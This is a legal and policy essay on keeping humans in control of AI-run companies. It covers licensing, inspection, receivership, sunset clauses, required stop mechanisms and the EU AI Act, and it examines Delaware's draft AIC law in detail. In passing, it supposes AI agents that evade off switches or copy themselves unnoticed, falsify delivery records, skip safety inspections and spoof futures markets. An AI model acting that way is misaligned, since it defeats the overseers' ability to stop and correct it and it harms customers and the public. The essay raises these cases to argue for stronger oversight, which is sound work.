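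After an AI-run company gets a licence, its owner can overnight swap the model that runs it or give it new tools, while the company's name and paperwork stay the same. When a bank replaces its chief executive, the supervisor can look into the new person's record, but an AI agent has no career to examine. A licence would therefore have to cover a particular version of the system, impose a duty to report significant changes, and let the regulator require new tests before those changes take effect. Regulators would have to decide which changes are significant, because if every minor update needed approval, owners would either stop fixing faults or stop reporting updates.

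Blycha and colleagues propose a registration scheme in which software would do part of this checking. Each registered system would carry machine-readable legal terms, evaluated as it acts, and revoking its authority would serve as a "legal kill switch". Revocation could be much faster than sending a letter to a registered office. But it works only on systems inside the scheme, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits.

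### Inspecting books, logs and models

A regulator must be able to see what a company is doing to enforce a purpose clause or the terms of a licence. American companies have little ground for withholding their records. In *Hale v. Henkel*, an officer of the MacAndrews & Forbes Company refused to give company papers to a federal grand jury conducting an antitrust investigation, partly because they might be incriminating. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a company has no privilege against incriminating itself. It reasoned that a human being's rights are older than the state, whereas a corporation is "a creature of the State" that holds its privileges on conditions, and the legislature may check whether it has kept to them.

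The justices still found this particular demand unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures. The demand covered every agreement and letter between the company and six others since its founding, along with letters from more than a dozen other companies. Handing all of it over could have halted the business.

Later cases rejected two ways of avoiding the ruling. In *Wilson v. United States* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an officer cannot withhold a company's papers even if he wrote them himself and they would incriminate him. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a man who was the only shareholder and ran the business alone argued that handing over the records would itself be testimony against him. The Court held, by five votes to four, that he kept the records as the company's representative and had to produce them, although prosecutors could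 not tell a jury that he personally had done so. The sole owner of an AI-run company would be in much the same position, and could not use the personal privilege against self-incrimination to keep the agent's logs from investigators.

Regulators can demand information without first suspecting a violation. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had demanded reports from several salt producers on how they were complying with an order it had obtained against them. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that an agency may investigate "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. A demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the request is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman treats this test as the governing standard for administrative subpoenas. She also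 discusses a 2011 case in which the Court denied AT&T the "personal privacy" exemption in the federal freedom of information law.

In *Morton Salt*, the Supreme Court gave companies less protection than people because companies owe their artificial status to the public and have a collective impact on society. Both reasons apply to AI persons. In *Hale*, the Court also gave companies some protection because they are associations of individuals, but that argument would be weaker for a company with no human members. Whether such a company could claim constitutional rights at all is a separate dispute.

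Inspectors would find it easier to obtain evidence about an AI agent's decisions than to interpret it. They can ask a human manager why the company raised its prices and compare the answer with the emails. An AI agent will also answer, but its answer may not describe the process that led to the decision, and nobody can read its intentions from its weights. Inspectors would need the agent's inputs, outputs and instructions, and the right to run the system on test cases. The Delaware draft covers part of this by defining a "record" to include everything an AI agent receives as input or creates as output.

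The regulator may also need evidence that someone else holds. A freight company that rents its model from a developer does not have the weights and may not have all the logs, and an order to the company covers only what it holds or controls. The statute should therefore give the regulator the same right against the developer. The developer is normally a company too, so it could not plead self-incrimination either.

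### Suspension and dissolution

States have traditionally gone to court to end misbehaving companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings* (2024), the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers. The Delaware Constitution requires the legislature to provide for such proceedings against corporations. That requirement might not cover a new type of AI-run company if it was not legally a corporation, and the statute creating it would then have to give the state this power.

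Judges are reluctant to dissolve a large organisation, since doing so also hurts employees, customers and members who did nothing wrong. New York's attorney general sued in 2020 to dissolve the National Rifle Association, and in 2022 a judge struck out that part of the case but let claims against its executives proceed. An AI-run company may have no employees, which would remove one reason for hesitating. Its customers could still suffer, especially if thousands relied on the same system.

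Courts are also slow compared with software. An agent could send fraudulent invoices all weekend before a judge reads the papers on Monday, which is a reason to let an official stop its new business before a hearing. The Delaware draft lets the Secretary of State suspend a participant immediately on reasonable grounds to believe that it has broken the law or is about to. The draft also excludes review under the state's Administrative Procedures Act. That is harder to justify, because a hearing within a few days would protect an owner from a mistaken or vindictive official without delaying the initial suspension.

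When an AI manages a company, the authorities must also decide whom to order to stop. If a company defies an injunction, a judge can fine it and jail the officers responsible. But a judge cannot jail an AI, and a fine may not deter a company that is about to fold. An effective order would have to name people and businesses that can cut off the AI, such as the owner, the bank and the firm that hosts it. Listing them when the company registers would save time in an emergency.

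### Taking over a running company

Stopping all of an AI agent's operations at once can itself cause harm. If the agent handles drug deliveries for forty hospitals, patients may need the deliveries to continue even after it starts falsifying its records. The legal tool for such cases is receivership, in which a court appoints someone to control a company's property and affairs, with authority to run, sell or wind them up.

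Bank resolution is the most developed version. When an American bank fails, its supervisor closes it and usually appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a public agency, as receiver. The FDIC takes over the powers of the bank's directors, officers and shareholders. It can sell the business to a healthy bank or move it into a temporary "bridge bank", and it can generally enforce the bank's contracts, even those that say they end on insolvency. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023. By Monday a bridge bank was open under a new chief executive, and depositors could access their money.

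A receiver's ability to take over an AI-run company would depend largely on preparation. Large banks have to write resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how somebody could break them up or wind them down. An AI-run company would need a simpler plan that gives a receiver the passwords and payment credentials, a current list of contracts and unfinished jobs, and a way to keep the business going with another system or with people. Without these, the receiver might have legal control of the company but depend on the agent it was appointed to remove for working knowledge of the company's affairs.

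The receiver would also have to decide whether to keep the agent running. Leaving it on with reduced permissions might be the quickest way to complete the deliveries, but a receiver who suspects the agent of falsifying records could not safely rely on its account of what remains to be done. If the model is rented, the developer could cancel the service as soon as the receiver takes over. The statute could block this for a few weeks, as banking law does with many contracts.

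Receivers for AI-run companies would lack the money and staff that the FDIC has for banks. The FDIC has an insurance fund, experienced employees and constant access to the banks' accounts. A state could give a court the power to appoint receivers for AI-run companies, as the Delaware draft does for winding them up, but it would still need people able to do the job. Someone would have to train and pay them, most plausibly out of fees on the companies.

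### Sunset clauses

Rost wanted sunset clauses in the bans on AI personhood. A sunset clause in a law that grants personhood favours caution, because supporters would need a majority to keep AI persons in existence. The expiry date can apply to the whole law or to each company formed under it.

Delaware's 1831 constitution limited most new companies to 20 years. Hanrahan describes how bills to grant, renew and amend individual charters took up much of the legislature's time, and how lobbyists pushed "wild-cat schemes" through for a fee. In 1897 the state moved to incorporation under general law. A single expiry date for the whole statute would avoid thousands of separate renewals, but it would also give every AI-run company a reason to lobby at the same time. The Delaware draft sets both kinds of expiry date, with 24 months for each test and 36 months for the Act itself.

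A company may reach its expiry date partway through a five-year lease, or before anyone discovers an injury it caused. The law should stop it from taking on new business from that date but keep it in existence long enough to pay its debts and answer lawsuits.

### Keeping the system capable of being stopped

All these powers depend on a company stopping when it is legally required to. This is a fair assumption for an ordinary company, because the staff go home, the bank freezes the account, and anyone who carries on does so at personal risk. Company law has therefore never needed a rule that it must be physically possible to stop a company's managers. But an AI agent may keep placing orders after its company is dissolved, for as long as it has electricity and a working password.

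A statute for AI persons would need to impose a new duty to maintain the technical ability to stop the system. The Delaware draft requires applicants to swear that they have the "technical and operational ability to terminate" their AI agent. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

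A duty to swear that an off-switch works is weak, because an owner may sincerely believe in a switch that nobody has tested. A stronger duty would require regular drills in front of an inspector. The switch would also have to work without the agent's cooperation and reach every copy the company runs, and a named human would have to be able to use it at any hour. The law should require suspension first and deletion only later, since investigators may need the stored system as evidence. That order also fits Alexander and Simon's view that a reversible off-switch would be easier to defend legally than permanent deletion.

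Drills cannot prove that a capable agent will never evade its off switch. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 warning from Anthropic's researchers that AI models may be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre, and an owner cannot switch off a copy that nobody knows about. A legal duty to maintain an off switch is still worth having because it makes the owner build and test one before an emergency.

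### Regulating the activity, whoever carries it out

A state can also regulate what the system does regardless of its legal status. Food hygiene rules, for example, apply to a restaurant whether it is a company or a partnership. The European Union's 2024 AI Act mostly works this way. Its main duties fall on providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed and put them on the market under their own names, and on deployers, who use the systems in their work.

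Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, including many tools for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar control. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Product law therefore already contains the oversight duty that is new to company law, though only for listed uses and not yet everywhere in practice. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

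Granting personhood would not by itself exempt an AI system from these rules. The Act defines providers and deployers to include any "natural or legal person", so an AI-run company that used a high-risk system would be a deployer and owe the same duties as any other company. It would need humans to carry out the oversight, because the Act reserves that role for natural persons.

National authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems and can order a dangerous one off the market. The Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models, the large models that developers build into many different products. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce their obligations by demanding documents, evaluating models, and requiring a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever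 is higher. These powers matter for AI persons because thousands of AI-run companies might depend on a handful of models. Restricting one model could affect every company that runs on it at once, so the power is strong but disruptive to use.

American states can bring ordinary lawsuits against AI developers. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The court can hear that claim without deciding the legal status of AI agents.

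The weakness of this route is that it covers only some activities. An AI agent that quotes prices and books lorries for a freight company probably does nothing on the EU's high-risk list, so Article 14 would not require anyone to be able to stop it. If it began assigning jobs to drivers based on their past behaviour, it probably would be on the list, because the Act covers the management of workers. Powers over the company apply in both cases, since they cover whatever the company does. Activity rules, in turn, apply to an AI agent even if its owner never registered it.

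Baeyaert's *Beyond Personhood* (2025) proposes combining the two by giving AI limited recognition in fields such as finance and medical diagnostics while keeping humans ultimately accountable. Regulators already have strong powers over activity in those fields, so recognition would be worthwhile only if it added something, such as a fund for victims. A legislature that granted personhood would have good reason to keep both sets of powers, because they fail in different circumstances.

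| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | Main weakness when AI manages the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend or repeal the status | Legislature | A vote, with no reason needed | Slow, and leaves the software running |
| Limit the purpose | Legislature sets the rule; regulator or court enforces it | Business outside the stated purpose | Founders can draft the purpose too broadly |
| License | Specialist regulator | An application or a significant change | The system can change after approval |
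| Inspect | Regulator, with courts to enforce its demands | A relevant and reasonably specific request | Records may not explain the system's decisions |
| Suspend | Regulator or court | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach or danger | The order needs a human being or business able to cut the system off |
| Dissolve | Usually a court, at the attorney general's request | Abuse of powers or serious illegality | Slow, and ends the company but not the software |
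| Appoint a receiver | Court or resolution authority | Insolvency, dissolution or serious misconduct | The receiver may lack the passwords, staff or knowledge to run the business |
| Sunset clause | Legislature, in advance | A fixed date | Companies that depend on renewal will lobby for it |
| Require a working stop mechanism | Regulator sets and tests it; a named human being operates it | Registration, regular drills and emergencies | Unknown copies, or an agent that gets round the switch |
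| Regulate the activity or product | Market authorities; in the EU, the Commission for general-purpose models | A listed use, or a breach by a provider or deployer | Uses outside the list escape its strictest duties |

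## How would Delaware's draft law keep humans in authority over AI-run companies?

Delaware's draft law would put most of these powers into one statute. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, dated 2 June 2026, has two main parts. One would create a new legal form, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), with a single owner (the member) and an AI agent as its manager. The other would create a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which selected businesses get temporary relief from some rules. During the trial, an AIC could exist only inside the sandbox.

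An invented company, Larkspur Holdings, illustrates how the provisions fit together. Larkspur is an ordinary Delaware LLC with one human owner, and it wants an AI agent to rent scaffolding to building firms. The agent would quote prices, sign contracts, pay other firms to put up the scaffolding and book safety inspections. The new company would be called Larkspur Scaffolding AIC, because the draft law requires every such company to include "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for in its name.

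### Getting into the sandbox

Larkspur applies to a Sandbox Committee, which has ten voting members and needs six votes to approve an application. The Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission are members because of the offices they hold. The governor appoints two Delaware lawyers and two people with experience of AI, and the Secretary of State appoints two more members. Four legislators also attend but cannot vote.

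The committee is less independent than this list suggests. Delaware's governor appoints the Secretary of State, and seven of the ten votes belong to people chosen by one or the other. Those seven could admit Larkspur over the objections of the Attorney General and the Chief Justice. A Chief Justice who had voted on Larkspur's application might also have to step aside if a case about its transactions reached the Delaware Supreme Court, which hears appeals from the Court of Chancery, where the draft sends disputes over an AIC's transactions.

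On the application form, Larkspur must describe the risks to customers and the public, and the emergency measures that could stop the agent if it exceeded its authority. It must also disclose any convictions or regulatory sanctions of its key personnel and swear that it can terminate the agent. The Secretary of State, or somebody the Secretary designates, acts as Sandbox Administrator and has only ten business days to review the application and consult other agencies. The committee normally has 30 days from filing, with limited extensions. The draft does not require anyone to test the agent or watch Larkspur switch it off.

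The standard for approval is also narrower than the form. Larkspur has to describe the danger to passers-by, but the committee only has to determine whether the plan protects "a counterparty" (an entity that does business with the AIC) if the test fails. The committee may attach conditions, so it could require liability insurance that covers pedestrians, but it doesn't have to.

Larkspur can also ask for exemptions from state laws, regulations and licensing requirements. The agency that administers a rule can veto an exemption from it, and the committee cannot override the veto. Criminal law, consumer protection law and liability for civil damages apply regardless. Spotlight Delaware reported that Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state committee that proposed the bill, could not predict which exemptions businesses would want. When a reporter asked the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer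 John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he answered "fair enough" and doubted that any company would try. Banking is the only business the draft rules out by name, so keeping AICs out of dangerous industries would depend largely on the agencies' vetoes.

### What the owner can change after approval

Once the committee approves, Larkspur forms the company by filing a certificate that includes a statement of purpose, such as "renting scaffolding to building companies in Delaware". The AIC has only the powers it needs for that purpose. But under the draft Larkspur may amend the statement at any time, and the Secretary of State must accept any amendment that meets the filing rules. Inside the sandbox, the approved application also limits the AIC, which can be suspended for doing business the application doesn't cover. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez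 has told the AI Commission that the state wants to move the new company form out of the sandbox if the trial goes well. The owner could then change the purpose without anyone's approval, unless legislators changed the rule on amendments.

Larkspur could replace the agent even more easily. The operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training, but Larkspur may change them without amending the agreement as long as the summary stays accurate. A summary such as "a language model with tools for pricing, payment and scheduling" would fit hundreds of systems. The committee could prevent such swaps by making approval of new versions a condition of entry.

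### Where the human beings are

The draft's general definition allows a human to be the member of an AIC. But under the sandbox rules, only entities organised in Delaware can apply, and the definition of "entity" excludes individuals. So the human founder of Larkspur Holdings cannot own an AIC during the trial, although the company can.

Some of the draft's rules prevent ownerless companies. One AIC cannot be the member of another. An AIC that loses its member dissolves at once, and no operating agreement can change this, which rules out Bayern's company with no members. Bayern's other arrangement could still work, however. Two ordinary LLCs that owned each other and followed an algorithm's instructions could propose one of the pair as an AIC's member. The committee would probably refuse if it noticed, but the draft does not require it to. Legislators could close this gap by requiring every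 applicant to identify a human who ultimately controls it, and by dissolving the AIC if nobody fills that role.

Larkspur must name an individual as its point of contact with the committee. It must also have a "member representative", an individual who acts for the owner and accepts the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts. The draft gives neither of them a duty to watch the agent or an express power to overrule it.

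Larkspur can exercise considerable control if it wants to. It chooses the agent, can read every company record and can dissolve the company at any time. It could also use the operating agreement to bar the agent from signing contracts above $50,000 without permission. The agreement legally binds the agent, but the limit will constrain the software only if somebody builds it in. The draft lets Larkspur decide how closely to supervise the agent, and defines an AI agent as software that works "without routine human supervision or intervention". Larkspur has to run the business itself only if the company has no agent, and it must then appoint a new one within 30 days.

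### Records, knowledge and lawsuits

The agent must document every action it takes in a signed record, and an electronic mark counts as a signature. Larkspur must also document its own actions and give the Administrator any record on request. It must keep the records for at least two years after it leaves the sandbox. That is too short. Some claimants have up to three years to sue after a dissolved AIC publishes notice of its dissolution, so Larkspur could lawfully delete the records while someone still had time to sue.

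Fraud and many other legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended, and an AIC could argue that software knows and intends nothing. The draft therefore presumes that the agent and the company know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or "can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. If a manufacturer emails the agent that it has recalled a batch of scaffold clamps, and the agent rents them out anyway, the draft would presume that both the agent and the company knew about the recall. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

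These presumptions are severe. A model trained on much of the public internet can derive very many facts, and the draft does not specify what evidence would rebut the presumption. Courts usually treat failure to avoid a foreseeable accident as negligence, but the draft would presume that the agent intended the harm. That could hurt the victim, because liability insurance commonly excludes harm that the policyholder intended. The presumptions also apply only to the agent and the AIC. They make it easier to win a case against the company, but a claimant who wants to hold Larkspur Holdings liable still has to prove what Larkspur itself knew or should have known.

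If a customer does not pay, only Larkspur can sue in the AIC's name. Supporters have described the arrangement more loosely. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) says that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction", and Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that agents might file lawsuits. The draft's stricter wording is better for human authority because an agent could not on its own sue the official who suspended it or file many lawsuits against a critic. Larkspur could still do either on the agent's advice.

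Larkspur, the AIC's owner, owes it duties of loyalty and care, but only Larkspur may go to court to enforce the AIC's rights. As a side effect, Larkspur would have to sue itself to enforce those duties, unless a bankruptcy trustee or receiver took over. The main exception is that creditors can enforce Larkspur's duty to put in capital.

### The owner's shield

Zeberkiewicz said that businesses would enter the sandbox to get limited liability. In return, Larkspur must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". The AIC must be a going concern with enough capital for its business and be able to pay its debts on time. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or similar assets. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, which the draft doesn't specify.

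Suppose the minimum is $250,000. Larkspur Scaffolding has $400,000 in cash, scaffolding worth $300,000 and liabilities of $420,000. Its assets exceed its liabilities by $280,000, so it meets the minimum. If it paid $50,000 in profit to Larkspur Holdings, the margin would fall to $230,000, so the draft would forbid the payment.

| What happened | Is Larkspur Holdings liable? |
|---|---|
| The AIC had adequate capital, and Larkspur had no reason to suspect a problem | No, unless another law makes it liable for its own conduct |
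| The AIC lacked adequate capital when it caused the harm | Possibly: a claimant may argue that the AIC was merely Larkspur's instrument or agent |
| Larkspur used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law" | Yes, however much capital the AIC had |
| Larkspur caused or allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose | Yes, however much capital the AIC had |
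| Larkspur took a profit knowing that it left the AIC short of capital | Yes, to the AIC, for the excess |

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the shield does not apply if the member fails to capitalise the company. The draft is more generous to owners, because a shortage of capital only lets a claimant make two legal arguments, which the claimant still has to win.

The exception for willful violations covers more than deliberate ones. A violation counts as willful if the person "knew or should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, which is close to a negligence test. A court would still have to decide whether an owner who left the agent running had "used" the company to break the law. The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, a practitioner's commentary, asks whether the activity log could become the evidence that defeats the shield. It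 could, because Larkspur has the right to read every entry, and a claimant would argue that it should have known what was there. That would be useful, since it would give owners a reason to read their logs.

The duty to add capital could matter more than any of these exceptions. Larkspur must contribute whatever is "necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor may enforce this duty. If a court ordered the company in the example to pay an injured pedestrian $2 million, its liabilities would rise to $2.42 million, and it would need assets of more than $2.67 million to pass the test again. It has $700,000, so the draft, read literally, would make Larkspur contribute more than $1.97 million, nearly the whole judgment.

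Larkspur would answer that the draft frees a member from liability for the company's debts, whether directly or "by way of contribution or otherwise". The drafters clearly intended to shield members, so a court might limit the duty to the ordinary needs of the business. But the wording leaves real doubt, and legislators should settle the matter before anyone forms an AIC. Jenkins (2026) notes in *Alternative Entities* that the legal commentator Ann Lipton also questions whether the new form would give owners the intended protection. Even if the pedestrian won on this point, Larkspur Holdings might have no money left to pay. It must prove that it has adequate capital when it applies, but the draft does not expressly require it to remain adequately capitalized.

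Another clause could hurt fraud victims. The AIC must reimburse its member (the owner) for liabilities incurred as a member, except those arising from a breach of the member's duties to the company or from an improper payment of profits. The exceptions don't mention fraud against outsiders, so a member that had to compensate defrauded customers could try to recover the money from the company those customers were also suing. A judge might well block this by finding that the fraud also breached the member's duty of loyalty to the company, but naming fraud as an exception would be safer.

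### Stopping the company

In June an official learns that the agent has been skipping safety inspections. The Administrator can immediately suspend Larkspur from the sandbox, or remove it and order the AIC dissolved, if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that one of six things has happened or is about to happen. The first five are a breach of the AIC rules, a crime, an unfair or deceptive trade practice, business outside the stated purpose, and business outside the approved application. The sixth is conduct that is against public policy or "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents", which could cover almost anything. This power gives officials more control than any other part of the draft.

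However, the provision refers to what "the sandbox participant" has done, meaning Larkspur Holdings, and the draft elsewhere treats the AIC as a separate entity. Larkspur's lawyers could therefore argue that the agent, not Larkspur, skipped the inspections. A court would probably reject that argument because it would defeat the provision's purpose, but adding "or its AIC or AI agent" would prevent the dispute.

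When the company is dissolved, Larkspur must wind it up, but the draft also does not expressly require Larkspur to turn off the agent, and no provision lets the Administrator do so. Larkspur has sworn that it can terminate the agent, but it could instead put the same agent to work for another of its businesses the next day. The committee could fill this gap by making rules.

Larkspur can appeal the suspension to the committee, but the Secretary of State chairs the committee and may also have ordered the suspension as Administrator. The committee's decision is final and cannot be reviewed under the state's Administrative Procedures Act. Admissions are also exempt from review under that Act, so a neighbour or rival firm could not use it to challenge the decision to admit Larkspur. An arbitrary suspension at least harms a business that volunteered for the trial, whereas a careless admission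 could harm people who never agreed to take part and have no right of appeal.

An AIC can also end in slower ways. Larkspur can dissolve it at will, and it would end automatically if Larkspur itself went bankrupt or dissolved. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the company for cause, such as lacking capital or going 30 days without an agent. The judge may choose a milder remedy. After dissolution, the company must pay its debts before Larkspur takes what remains. Known claimants who receive a formal notice have at least 120 days to submit their claims. If a valid claim arrives after the company has paid out its remaining assets, Larkspur owes no more than it received in that final payment.

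### A trial that could expire before its report

Each test may last up to 24 months, and the sandbox closes 30 months after the state starts it, so only businesses that enter in the first six months could count on the full 24 months. The Act expires 36 months after enactment. The state may take six months to start the sandbox, and if it does, the sandbox and the Act would end together.

The committee's final report is due up to six months after the last test ends, by which time the Act could have lapsed. Legislators might therefore have to decide on an extension using interim reports, which the draft allows but does not require, instead of the "full record" that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise. Requiring the committee to report in the second year would be an easy improvement.

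The Act's expiry could also leave companies that are still settling their debts without rules for paying creditors and winding up. Those rules are part of the Act, and the draft has no clause to keep them in force for these companies.

### What an injured stranger could find out

Before the agent deals with a building firm, the AIC must tell the firm who owns it, when the trial will end, and how to complain to the Administrator or the Attorney General. It must also disclose that it has a liability shield and that the state does not endorse it. Only entities can be customers in the trial, so the agent could not rent scaffolding to a homeowner or to a builder trading in his own name. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez omit this limit from their article, although it is one of the draft's better protections for consumers.

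A pedestrian under the scaffold gets no disclosure, and giving one in advance would hardly be practical. After an accident, the pedestrian could check the public certificate of formation, which would show who owns the company and which registered agent accepts legal papers for it. The agent must have a staffed office in Delaware and represent more than 50 other entities, which makes it hard for an AIC to list an address where nobody accepts those papers. So the supporters are right that an injured person would have an identifiable party to sue.

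Finding out what went wrong would be harder. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, notes that many AIC records would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. The exemption covers records that officials obtain from applicants and participants, including Larkspur's own description of the risks and any report of an earlier accident. Officials may share these with other regulators, grand juries and the state auditor. The pedestrian could demand the logs after suing, but before then would have no way to learn if three other AICs had reported the same fault. Some secrecy is defensible because companies may report failures more candidly if competitors cannot read the reports. Publishing accident summaries without the companies' names would keep most of that benefit.

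The pedestrian might also have to argue about where to sue. The draft would give the Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury, exclusive jurisdiction over disputes "arising out of or in connection with" an AIC's transactions in the sandbox. That phrase suits a dispute over an unpaid invoice, but Larkspur could try to apply it to an injury from rented scaffolding. Legislators could prevent this by excluding injury claims from people who had no contract with the company.

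### The case for the draft and the people making it

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban on autonomous businesses would fail and that the activity would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They would instead give these businesses a legal identity, for much the same reasons Gervais and Nay gave in 2023. Callahan told the state committee that this future had already arrived, because Morgan Stanley was giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms, and that nobody was clearly accountable when things went wrong. The example shows that agents already trade, but it is weaker evidence of an accountability gap, since Morgan Stanley is a well-known company and each trade presumably belongs to an account holder.

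The draft is easier to defend when compared with existing law. A founder can already put an AI agent in charge of an ordinary Delaware LLC and have limited liability, and no statute requires minimum capital, a signed log or a sworn statement that the agent can be switched off. An AIC would be under tighter control. But the new form is voluntary, so a founder who dislikes its conditions can stay with the LLC. The sandbox would probably attract careful businesses that want clearer liability protection or an exemption from a particular rule. Legislators would learn from them, but the companies that most need supervision would stay outside. To reach those companies, Delaware would have to apply the same conditions to every company that an AI agent runs without routine supervision, whatever its legal form.

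Nay has a commercial interest in the proposal. He is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software and leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. The Innovation Attorney puts the company's June 2026 valuation at $1.2 billion and describes a product that checks each action an agent takes against the agent's authority and records the result. The commentary overstates the draft in claiming that an AIC's contracts would bind it only if its compliance system could prove the agent's authority, a condition the draft does not contain. The draft would require every AIC to keep the kind of record that Norm Ai's software produces, but it would not require anyone to buy that software.

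The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* pointed out that Nay's co-author, Patibanda-Sanchez, is the official who would run the scheme. She would chair the committee and set the minimum capital. She has also told the AI Commission that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to Spotlight Delaware. When the investor Mark Cuban wrote in April that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency, Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" This doesn't make the supporters' arguments wrong, but it is a good reason to give decisions on capital and appeals to someone who isn't responsible for attracting companies to Delaware.

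### Criticism and current status

Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the liability shield looked too generous and was not justified well enough, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). How generous it is depends on how courts would read the duty to add capital, since some readings could leave owners with very little protection. Baker's complaint about the justification is stronger. Zeberkiewicz answers that an AIC resembles any other limited liability company. But one traditional reason for limiting liability is that scattered investors cannot watch the people who manage their money, whereas an AIC has one owner, which picks the manager, can retrain it and may read a record of everything it does.

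Jenkins, who writes for a website for corporate lawyers, objects to the whole idea, asking why anyone would protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. This objection is harder to apply to a company that rents out scaffolding, but the draft doesn't limit how capable or dangerous an AIC's agent may be.

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer asking for documents about the AIC, including safety assessments and details of industry's involvement. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, the committee announced an investigation into "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency". Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot, which also reports that Meyer's office was reviewing the letter.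 A committee chairman cannot block a state bill, so Delaware can go ahead unless Congress passes a law to prevent it.

Quinn reported that nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly by 19 November. State Representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it until 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, including $1,000 a year on each AIC, it will need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

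## Which human beings would have to answer for an AI person?

Delaware's draft would give every AIC an owner, but during the trial that owner would be another company, and no human would have a duty to watch the agent. Other proposals call for a human controller, an identified person who can direct an AI person and is legally answerable for it. A court can fine or dissolve an AI person but can't imprison it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) adds that human agents and shareholders ultimately stand behind an ordinary company's decisions, whereas personhood for AI could let people hide behind "synthetic fronts".

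Suppose an AI agent trades natural gas futures for a small investment firm called Tern. At 2:10 a.m. it starts placing large sell orders and cancelling them seconds later. Other traders expect the price to fall, so the price dips and the agent buys at the lower price. By 4:30 a.m. it has made $900,000. This tactic is called spoofing, and American law forbids it in futures markets if the trader intended from the start to cancel the orders. Tern's staff are all asleep, and none of them told the agent to do it.

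A regulator would start with Tern, whose account the agent used. Holding the individual who started the agent responsible would be harder. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who gives a team of AI agents their first instructions and then leaves them to work without oversight. It notes that it is difficult to hold that founder vicariously liable (liable for another's wrong) when the wrong was committed by software rather than a legal person.

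### Five ways to put a human being behind the agent

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes using two companies. The AI agent runs an operating company, which can own assets and make contracts within a stated purpose. A holding company owns the operating company, acts as its director and bears ultimate legal liability. A human being with fiduciary duties (loyalty and care) controls the holding company, which can veto the agent's decisions or shut it down. The operating company must publish quarterly reports, undergo annual audits and keep secure logs of significant decisions. If the operating company breaks criminal law, the agent loses its autonomy and the holding company takes over. Brensing favours Cyprus or Malta, partly because both allow one company to be the director of another, and a pilot in Cyprus is under development.

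Hoel and Aguirre want human control instead of personhood. They recommend registering AI systems, keeping them under the control of natural persons, and making their decisions readable by a court, so that nobody can use an AI system to avoid liability. Blycha and colleagues would also tie each registered system to an identified legal person, but that person could be a company. An investigator might then follow the register from one company to the next without finding a human being.

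Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) along with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Institute for Family Studies and many other groups. The declaration opposes AI personhood. It also says, in a passage quoted in the forum post *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, that whoever deploys an AI system must remain legally responsible for what they do with it.

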